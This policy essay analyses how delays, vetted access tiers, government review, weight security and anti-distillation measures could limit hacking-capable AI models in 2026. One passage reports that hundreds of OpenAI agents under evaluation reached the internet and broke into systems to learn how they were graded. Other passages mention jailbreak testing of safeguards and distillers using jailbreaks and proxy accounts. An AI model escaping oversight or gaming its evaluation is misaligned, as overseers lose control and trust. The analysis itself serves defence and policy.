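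During the break-in at Hugging Face, closed models refused to help the company's defenders, but an open Chinese model did. Supporters of openness often cite this episode. Andrew Ng, in The Batch, calls it a clear example of open models making defence easier, and CEPA, a policy institute, warns lawmakers against delaying models that defenders need. But the episode shows only that defenders need a model that will help them, and an account with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders would have met that need without giving the model to everyone. Defenders can, however, run open models on their own machines when speed matters most, an advantage Nvidia stresses in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

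Cost is less of an obstacle to attackers than Lambert hoped. In April he guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and need around a hundred high-end chips, costing about $10,000 a day. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, less than five months later GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and it has 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as Lambert guessed.

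### The test of 2026

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the warnings made in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, with attackers holding unknown exploits for nearly all software. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Wiblin's prediction is the easiest to prove wrong, while Anthropic's would be compatible with almost any outcome.

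On 6 October Lambert said the alarm had been mistaken. GLM-5.3 had crossed the feared threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that anything had changed. He wrote that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the leak would have led to more attacks, but that it would have sped up an existing trend rather than started a new kind of danger.

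GLM-5.3 was a reasonable stand-in for Mythos Preview on exploits. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Lambert's conclusion is less sound, because only 39 days had passed since the release and planning a serious attack can take longer. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, adds that an attack can happen without anyone publicly tracing it to a particular model.

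More importantly, GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. September may have been quiet because the capability was never so dangerous, or because the head start worked. Lambert himself had asked in April how much people could clean up with months of private access. His evidence fits both explanations, so we can't learn much from it about what an open release in April would have done.

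After October's wave of critical vulnerabilities, Lambert wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He said he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and he was no longer sure it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still made the good argument that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious web page.

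The events of October don't prove the pessimists right about open weights, either. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found the worst flaw, in the web programming language PHP, with OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that they were trying to get it fixed. Lambert has pointed out that public reports link most AI-assisted attacks to closed models. This is partly because only closed models leave records that a developer can report on.

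By the end of October, the year's events seemed to fit a damaging period of instability best, less severe than Wiblin had predicted but worse than Lambert's "fine". They don't show how much worse it would have been without the delay.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly to the first small one. He concludes that campaigners should state their prediction, save their political capital, and let the first billion-dollar hack prompt restrictions. The weakness of this plan is that a ban after the first disaster would stop only the next model, because the one that caused the disaster would still be on thousands of computers.

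### What a month of delay is worth

Delay makes people safer only through the extra defensive work they complete during it. If nobody repairs anything, the same attack happens later.

Suppose a set of computer systems is exposed to a new kind of attack, and each month defenders fix a share r of those still exposed. After T months, a share (1 − r)ᵀ of the original set is still exposed.

| Fixed each month | Exposed after 5 months | Exposed after 7 months |
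|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 87% |
| 10% | 59% | 48% |
| 20% | 33% | 21% |

If defenders repair 10 percent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, extending the delay from five months to seven protects another 11 percent of all systems. Doubling the repair speed protects another 26 percent within the original five months. At the slower speed, defenders would need about ten and a half months in total to protect as many.

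Faster repair also keeps reducing exposure after the model is released, because repairs continue. Suppose there are 100 exposed systems, and each month that one of them stays exposed after release counts as one "system-month." If 10 percent of the remaining systems are repaired each month, a five-month delay leaves about 590 system-months of exposure, and a seven-month delay leaves 478. At 20 percent a month, a five-month delay leaves only 164. Faster repair may cost much more than delay, so a planner also has to compare costs.

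If a share r of the systems still exposed is protected each month, then after T months of delay, one more month protects r(1 − r)ᵀ of all systems. After five months, that is 5.9 percent of systems if r is 10 percent, but only 1.8 percent if r is 2 percent and 1.6 percent if r is 50 percent. Further delay is therefore most useful when defenders are making steady progress but still have many systems left to protect. With 10,000 systems and an average loss of $20,000 for each one still exposed on release day, a sixth month would save about $11.8 million if r is 10 percent. If holding the model back for that month costs society more than this, the extra delay isn't worth it.

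The same formula applies to the argument for openness. Restrictions that lengthen the delay may also keep the model from people who would use it to make repairs. Suppose restrictions extend the delay from five months to seven but cut the monthly repair rate from 10 to 7 percent. At the end of the delay, 60 percent of the systems are still exposed, slightly more than the 59 percent without restrictions. Anyone proposing a restriction should therefore estimate its effect on both r and T.

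The model leaves out a good deal. Defenders usually fix the easy systems first, so r falls over time, and some old machines never get fixed. Programmers keep adding new flaws. Some systems also matter more than others, and an attacker who needs only one power company will look for one that is still exposed. The model assumes that attackers have nothing before the release, but some of them misuse closed models or have copies of their own. Nobody knows T in advance, so a planner who expects seven months and gets five won't have made the repairs scheduled for the last two.

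### Where the rule fails

Several threats at once can overwhelm the people responding to them. If a team fixes 20 percent of its still-exposed systems each month, 33 percent of its systems are exposed after five months. If it has to split its time evenly between two threats, it fixes only 10 percent a month for each, and 59 percent are exposed to each threat after five months. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances if AI advances so fast that new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil all arrive within a few years.

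The rule also gives poor guidance when a defence takes years and protects nobody until it is finished. A five-month delay is too short to finish a three-year vaccine programme unless the programme started long before. Amodei fears that biology will be like this, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take several years even in the best case. The extra months that defenders against hacking had in 2026 would then be of little use, and the choice would be between starting the defence very early and restricting the capability for much longer. That makes the virologist red line of Hendrycks and colleagues easier to justify than a similar rule for hacking.

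Alexander is less worried about biology. The median non-state bioterrorist attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and he expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that a small attack would give warning. He acknowledges the main objection, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt one before AI makes attackers a thousand times as effective. The experience of 2026 can't settle this, because it involved hacking rather than biology.

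Toner rightly excludes AI systems that escape human control. Such a system can do harm before anyone publishes its weights, so the buffer gives no protection against it. The attackers at Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the internet and broke in to find out how they were being graded. Delaying the release of open weights could not have prevented that. Alexander is content to wait for a first disaster in hacking, but he also makes an exception for AI systems that escape control, because a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would try to give no warning until it was ready.

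## Limiting who can use the most capable models

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in 2026 by limiting who could use Mythos Preview. In a staged release, the developer of a closed model tests it, briefs the government, and then gives vetted defenders access. The developer next opens a monitored version to everyone else, and widens or withdraws access as it learns more.

### The stages of a release

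The developer decides when testing is finished, based on capability tests and red-teaming, in which people try to get past the model's safeguards. In June Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted defenders, and as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once. More testing might have found one, but defenders would have had to wait longer for the model.

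Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. This was voluntary, so the developers decided what to show and when. A longer review lets officials test more and warn more agencies. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft order in May allowed the government up to 90 days for review, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order has 30. If officials had kept Mythos Preview to themselves for 90 days from 7 April, and Z.ai had still published GLM-5.3 on day 143, other defenders would have had 53 days with the model before attackers had something close to it. With a 30-day review, those defenders would have had 113 days.

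Next, the developer chooses which defenders get access, based on how many other people depend on their software and whether they can keep an account secure. Giving more groups access lets them use the model for repairs sooner, but it also creates more accounts that somebody could steal or misuse.

General access depends on how well the filters work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and hands risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them will usually unlock something harmless. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Crude filters let a developer release sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*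 says the alternative in biology was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter.

After release, the developer or a government may want to pull a model back because of a new jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to tools people already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion should also guide decisions to widen access. Once anyone can download a model with the same capabilities, the restriction stops few attackers and still hinders defenders.

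### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so their head start was longer than the 143 days counted from the announcement.

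Members could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic asked them to share what they could of what they learned. Credits covered substantial use during the preview. After that, the price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A search that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would therefore cost $3,750, which a bank could easily pay but is a lot for a volunteer. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source foundations and let volunteer maintainers apply for access through a separate programme.

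Most hospitals, utilities and foreign governments had no access in April. According to Axios, the Wall Street Journal reported late that month that the White House had urged Anthropic not to admit more users. Anthropic still added about 150 organisations on 2 June. They were in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

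Giving a second group of defenders access can protect more systems than delaying attackers for longer. Suppose the first members are responsible for 40 percent of all exposed systems and repair a tenth of their remaining exposed systems each month, while nobody else repairs anything. After five months, 84 percent of all systems are still exposed. If the developer admits a second group after two months, responsible for another 40 percent, the figure falls to 73 percent. If only the first group has access but attackers are held off for two more months, it falls to 79 percent.

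Letting in more members adds risk. If each member has a 0.5 percent chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one of 50 members loses control is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22 percent. With 200 members it is 63 percent. But the developer can close a stolen account, and if it would notice the theft within days, on this calculation it is better to let more defenders in early. The main reservation is that the first members' repairs also protect many machines besides their own. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a small clinic outside Glasswing gets the fix too, so the first 50 organisations may have covered much more than 40 percent.

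### Registering security professionals

Hand-picking members doesn't scale to the many thousands of people who work in security. OpenAI took applications from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its own application scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and began moving Glasswing's members into the top tier.

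| Work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| Writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission | Red Team Access, for organisations only, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for organisations only |
| The most sensitive work or model | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations with separate approval |

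Anthropic offers its Mythos models in every tier, with looser filters in higher tiers. By contrast, OpenAI doesn't let Blue members use its specialised hacking models, and it gives them its newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only with the ordinary safeguards.

An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe the work, and may also have to take a live selfie. For Daybreak Blue, an individual needs an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key. Anthropic requires much more of a firm that wants to write exploits. Such a firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public register of software flaws. A small firm with neither needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic aims to answer Defense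 applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed its Red Team decisions. It reviews Specialized applications together with the American government and sets no deadline for them.

An identity check can't show what somebody intends, so both schemes also rely on monitoring what members do. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data for this purpose, except for organisations that are already exempt from data retention. Misuse by one of those organisations would be harder to investigate.

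### The American government's part

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the government a formal role in this process. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model counts, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

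Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, although the directive had not ordered a general shutdown. Glasswing's members could still use Mythos Preview, which the directive didn't cover.

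Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific reason. The reason turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find them, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

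The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that this followed security commitments by Anthropic, which promised officials expanded early access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

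OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

Adam Conner argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that all this amounts to licensing. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but says that together the steps let the administration set the standard, decide who gets early access and determine when the public may use a model. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. Critics on the other side of politics agree that this is licensing.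 Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, had already described the spring intervention over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

The best reply comes from a writer for Just Security, who points out that a compulsory permit system would need a basis in statute and that courts would quickly stop one without it. But when a developer complies voluntarily, there is no order for a court to block. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after watching Anthropic lose its best product overnight. "Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what those two companies experienced in June and July. It is harder to say how far it applies to later releases, because the rules are secret.

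Few of these critics oppose all government power. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order built the right structure but should have made it mandatory. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law.

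### How access schemes fail

A rival may reach the same ability much sooner than expected. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another AI company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Within weeks, AISI's tests showed that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. Limiting access to Mythos Preview remained useful because OpenAI kept strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and loosened them only for vetted users. Independent test results are the first sign that a rival has caught up, but someone also has to check whether the rival's ordinary customers can use the ability. If they can, the first developer should give more defenders access immediately.

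Members might resell their access. The proxy network that Anthropic found, with its 20,000 fraudulent accounts, used the company's ordinary service, and access with weaker filters would be worth more. Both companies forbid resale, and several of their technical rules make it harder. A buyer can't copy a physical key the way he can copy a password. Anthropic's access codes for Defense members' software expire within seven days, and OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. These rules don't stop a member from typing in questions for a paying outsider, but a developer can look for accounts that suddenly probe the systems of many unrelated companies, are active around the clock, or send more requests than their registered users plausibly could.

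Small maintainers and organisations in poorer countries can be shut out even when they formally qualify. A volunteer needs time to apply, a paid plan and, at OpenAI, a hardware key. For an organisation abroad, the obstacle may be its government. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) rules, Anthropic says it considers the local legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel a member to hand over access. That is a reasonable concern, but a careful bank may be rejected because of where it is. Developers could show how often qualified applicants are shut out by publishing approval rates and waiting times by country and size of organisation, along with the share of widely used open-source projects whose maintainers have access.

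People who can't rely on American models may use Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June directive and advertised access without borders. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the directive, so it can't show the directive's effect, and Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before June. Their argument about trust is more convincing, because a foreign hospital that lost Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to keep a model that no one else can switch off.

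Finally, the rules may be secret or arbitrary. Signs of this are that developers can't find out in advance whether their models are covered, that orders come without reasons, and that models that can do the same thing are treated differently. All three appeared in 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to hurt a company it disliked. Conner worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

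Companies can also withdraw access arbitrarily. Anthropic asked the government for a fair and transparent process, yet it reserves the right to withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion when it sees a violation of its policies. OpenAI apologised for an error that disrupted some users' access to Daybreak, but told those who had to reapply that they might not get it back. Frequent reversals on appeal would be a warning sign of arbitrary decisions, as would the lack of any appeal process.

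### Head start or cartel

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two developers now help decide which defenders get the best tools. In April, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got a model that most of their smaller competitors couldn't buy at any price. Months of exclusive use could let them permanently win customers from those competitors.

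The case for a head start is much stronger for members who maintain shared software than for security firms. When Apple or a volunteer maintainer repairs shared software, everyone who runs it benefits, including Apple's competitors, whereas when a security firm uses the model to improve a product, most of the benefit goes to the firm and its customers. So a developer should decide who goes first by what software they are responsible for, and should admit competing security firms at the same time. Choosing members also gives a developer power over companies that may one day compete with it. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large projects of this kind.

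An end date would also help. Anthropic had widened access to Mythos 5 in August, but it added Mythos models to the Cyber Verification Program only on 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. By then, small firms outside the scheme could get a similar tool from Z.ai for building exploits from known flaws. Anthropic still had some reason to vet users of the newer Mythos models, which could do more, but much less reason to keep restricting abilities that anyone could already get from GLM-5.3.

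## Stopping theft and copying of closed models

Vetting users limits who has a capability only as long as nobody steals the model's weights or trains a good copy on its answers. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once. Training a copy on the model's answers, called distillation, is slower and may produce a worse model, but it requires only accounts on the developer's service.

### What a thief could take

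Weights are the easiest asset to guard because they are a file that the developer can keep in a few places. A developer's methods are harder to guard because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research institute RAND. Experts at their workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

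Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model the same day. A stolen method helps only someone who also has the chips, data and engineers to train a model, although it may then improve every model they build. Protecting weights therefore does more to keep hacking tools from criminals than protecting methods does. The exception is cheap techniques for improving a finished model, such as better instructions or tools, which a small team could use to get more out of an open-weight model.

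Training data needs protection too, because part of a developer's know-how lies in how it selects and cleans the data. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, add that an attacker who can alter the data could plant a hidden weakness in the model.

### Five levels of security

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights*, also for RAND. The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive is a co-author. They range from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The report also defines five security levels (SL), based on which attackers a system can probably stop:

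| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states' hackers, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same hackers, in most of their top-priority operations |

Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to an effort by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, lasting years and costing up to $1 billion.

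*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, though even that may be too high. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it aims to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Mowshowitz.

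Some lapses in 2026 were also basic. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began. Reaching a model through an account is less serious than taking its weights, because the developer can close the account. But a company that makes such mistakes may be less secure in practice than its list of controls suggests.

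SL3 may not be enough to keep a capability from criminals. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep it secret, but it might pass the model to a company that publishes weights. Criminals are also getting better tools. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A gang using GLM-5.3 may be able to carry out attacks that RAND in 2024 expected only from stronger groups.

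### What better security costs

Many useful controls are ordinary. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve access to weights, staff computers run only approved software, and people with special privileges must log in again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If a model's weights took up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need 18 days at ten megabits per second, which gives the security team far longer to notice. If the thief shrank the file to a quarter of its size by storing the numbers less precisely, copying it at the slower speed would take under five days. The limit doesn't prevent the theft of methods, which may be short enough to send in an email.

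A developer can improve its security within months if it is willing to pause other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a push, which began in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new features. It removed accounts with standing access to weights and made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams met their targets by early summer, about three months after the push began. That is more than half the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so a developer should start such a push before it has the dangerous model. Anthropic has set July 2027 as the target for a further round of improvements.

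Reaching SL5 would take years. Thiergart and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Under their draft, developers would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, in shielded buildings, on machines that run only approved and signed code, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. Most of the long delays come from construction and hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the main processor to protect their memory, and Nvidia's commercial security doesn't cover physical attacks. Chip makers need years to change such designs. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

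A model on a network with no outside connections can't serve customers over the internet. SL5 therefore suits a model that a developer uses only for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. SL5 would not have suited Mythos Preview, because defenders needed access to it.

Anthropic's safety roadmap illustrates how hard isolation is. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much isolation slowed ordinary work and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into physical security.

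Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and wants the American government to own them. Companies have little reason to pay for this on their own, because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and a competitor that spent less on security could get ahead. Nevo also proposes small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. These could house a model found to be dangerous after training. It seems better to start with the pilot sites, because nobody could build a full-scale site within the few months that a head start lasts.

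The main defence for methods is compartmentalisation, meaning that each employee learns only what the job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most developers could adopt the two lowest of their five levels quickly and with little disruption. The top two levels would require a company to restrict remote work, travel and conversation, and the limits on conversation would probably slow research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates both weight security and the protection of methods as "medium" in readiness, meaning that real-world use would still take significant effort.

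### How distillation works, and how developers catch it

Distillers can do more with a stronger model than train on its answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which gives a model in training a score to improve. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Other distillers ask the stronger model for tasks instead of answers, then have their own model practise on them.

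By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek collected over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. They used roughly 24,000 accounts, so each account averaged about 690 exchanges. Even if every account had lasted only a month, the average would have been 23 a day, which a busy programmer can easily exceed. A rate limit on each account would therefore have stopped very little, so limits have to apply to groups of linked accounts.

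Developers find such groups by looking for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace some of the accounts to particular researchers. It has also built classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and is working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

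Faster detection makes copying more expensive because a distiller gets fewer exchanges from each account and so needs more accounts. If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 exchanges on average, the three companies would have needed about 165,000 accounts. Identity checks also raise the price of each account. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types distillers had exploited most often. Honest students and researchers have to go through those checks too.

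Shared alerts help against distillers that move between services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the companies hold back because competition law might forbid some exchanges between rivals. In 2014, American regulators issued a short policy statement that removed a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information. Doing the same for distillation would cost almost nothing.

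### The dispute in 2026

Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He alleged that they used jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He promised that the government would warn American developers about campaigns, help them coordinate and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable, but the memorandum imposes no penalties.

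By late July Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and of having access to Nvidia chips that fall under American export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. Fable 5 was publicly available for a few days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, which left about a month at most. Moonshot could have collected many answers in that time, but K3 must have gained most of its general ability earlier.

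The Decoder's article includes no reply from Moonshot. Researchers at the firm Graphistry made a similar claim about Z.ai, suggesting that its GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when a reporter asked about it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. China's commerce ministry called such allegations groundless. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) describes the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about Chinese open models.

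Members of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, The Next Web reported, and a House committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify distillers and the services that supply them with fraudulent accounts, and would create a public list of offenders. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security sees this discretion as useful, because the government could offer to hold off if a company stops distilling. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends that the government go further and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

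Sanctions could disrupt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and they can't easily reach developers who never use an American service. Once one company has distilled an ability into a model and published the weights, others can learn from that model.

### How much distillation matters

Anthropic says these Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It has a commercial interest in that claim and uses it to argue for export controls. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any particular company relies on distillation.

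Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but weak at building exploits. That fits The Decoder's suggestion that K3 copied only what Anthropic's filters let through. It also fits the simpler explanation that Moonshot had not yet trained K3 much on exploits.

Other Chinese models have done better than their alleged sources. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios based on unpublished flaws his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it, and so did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop in compressed form beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. The test was small, and the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still did better than GLM 5.1. Even so, the results contradict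 the White House's claim that distilled models only appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks.

A copied model can become better at hacking than its source because hacking is easy to practise. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so a model can try thousands of times and learn from its successes without seeing anyone else's answers. Z.ai credits this kind of training for GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Z.ai has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, and the American agencies allege that it also distilled GPT-5.5. Distillation may have given Z.ai a good general model sooner, and practice may then have made that model good at hacking.

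### How many months these measures could add

No public estimate exists for any of these measures, but the events of 2026 suggest some rough limits.

Better protection of weights can keep a theft from eliminating the open-weight lag, but it can't make the lag longer than it would be without theft. If somebody had stolen and published Mythos Preview in its first week, defenders would have lost nearly all of the 143 days before GLM-5.3. If, for illustration, the chance of this was 10 percent and better security would have halved it, the average gain would be 5 percent of 143 days, or about a week. That is small, but Anthropic's push in April would still be justified if it prevented even one such theft.

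Protecting methods could add more time, at least against a rival that is short of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. By that measure, protecting a secret that halves the computation needed for training gains up to eight months, and protecting one that saves 20 percent gains about two and a half. Nobody knows how many secrets leak, and the real gain from protecting one is often much smaller because others find some within a few weeks.

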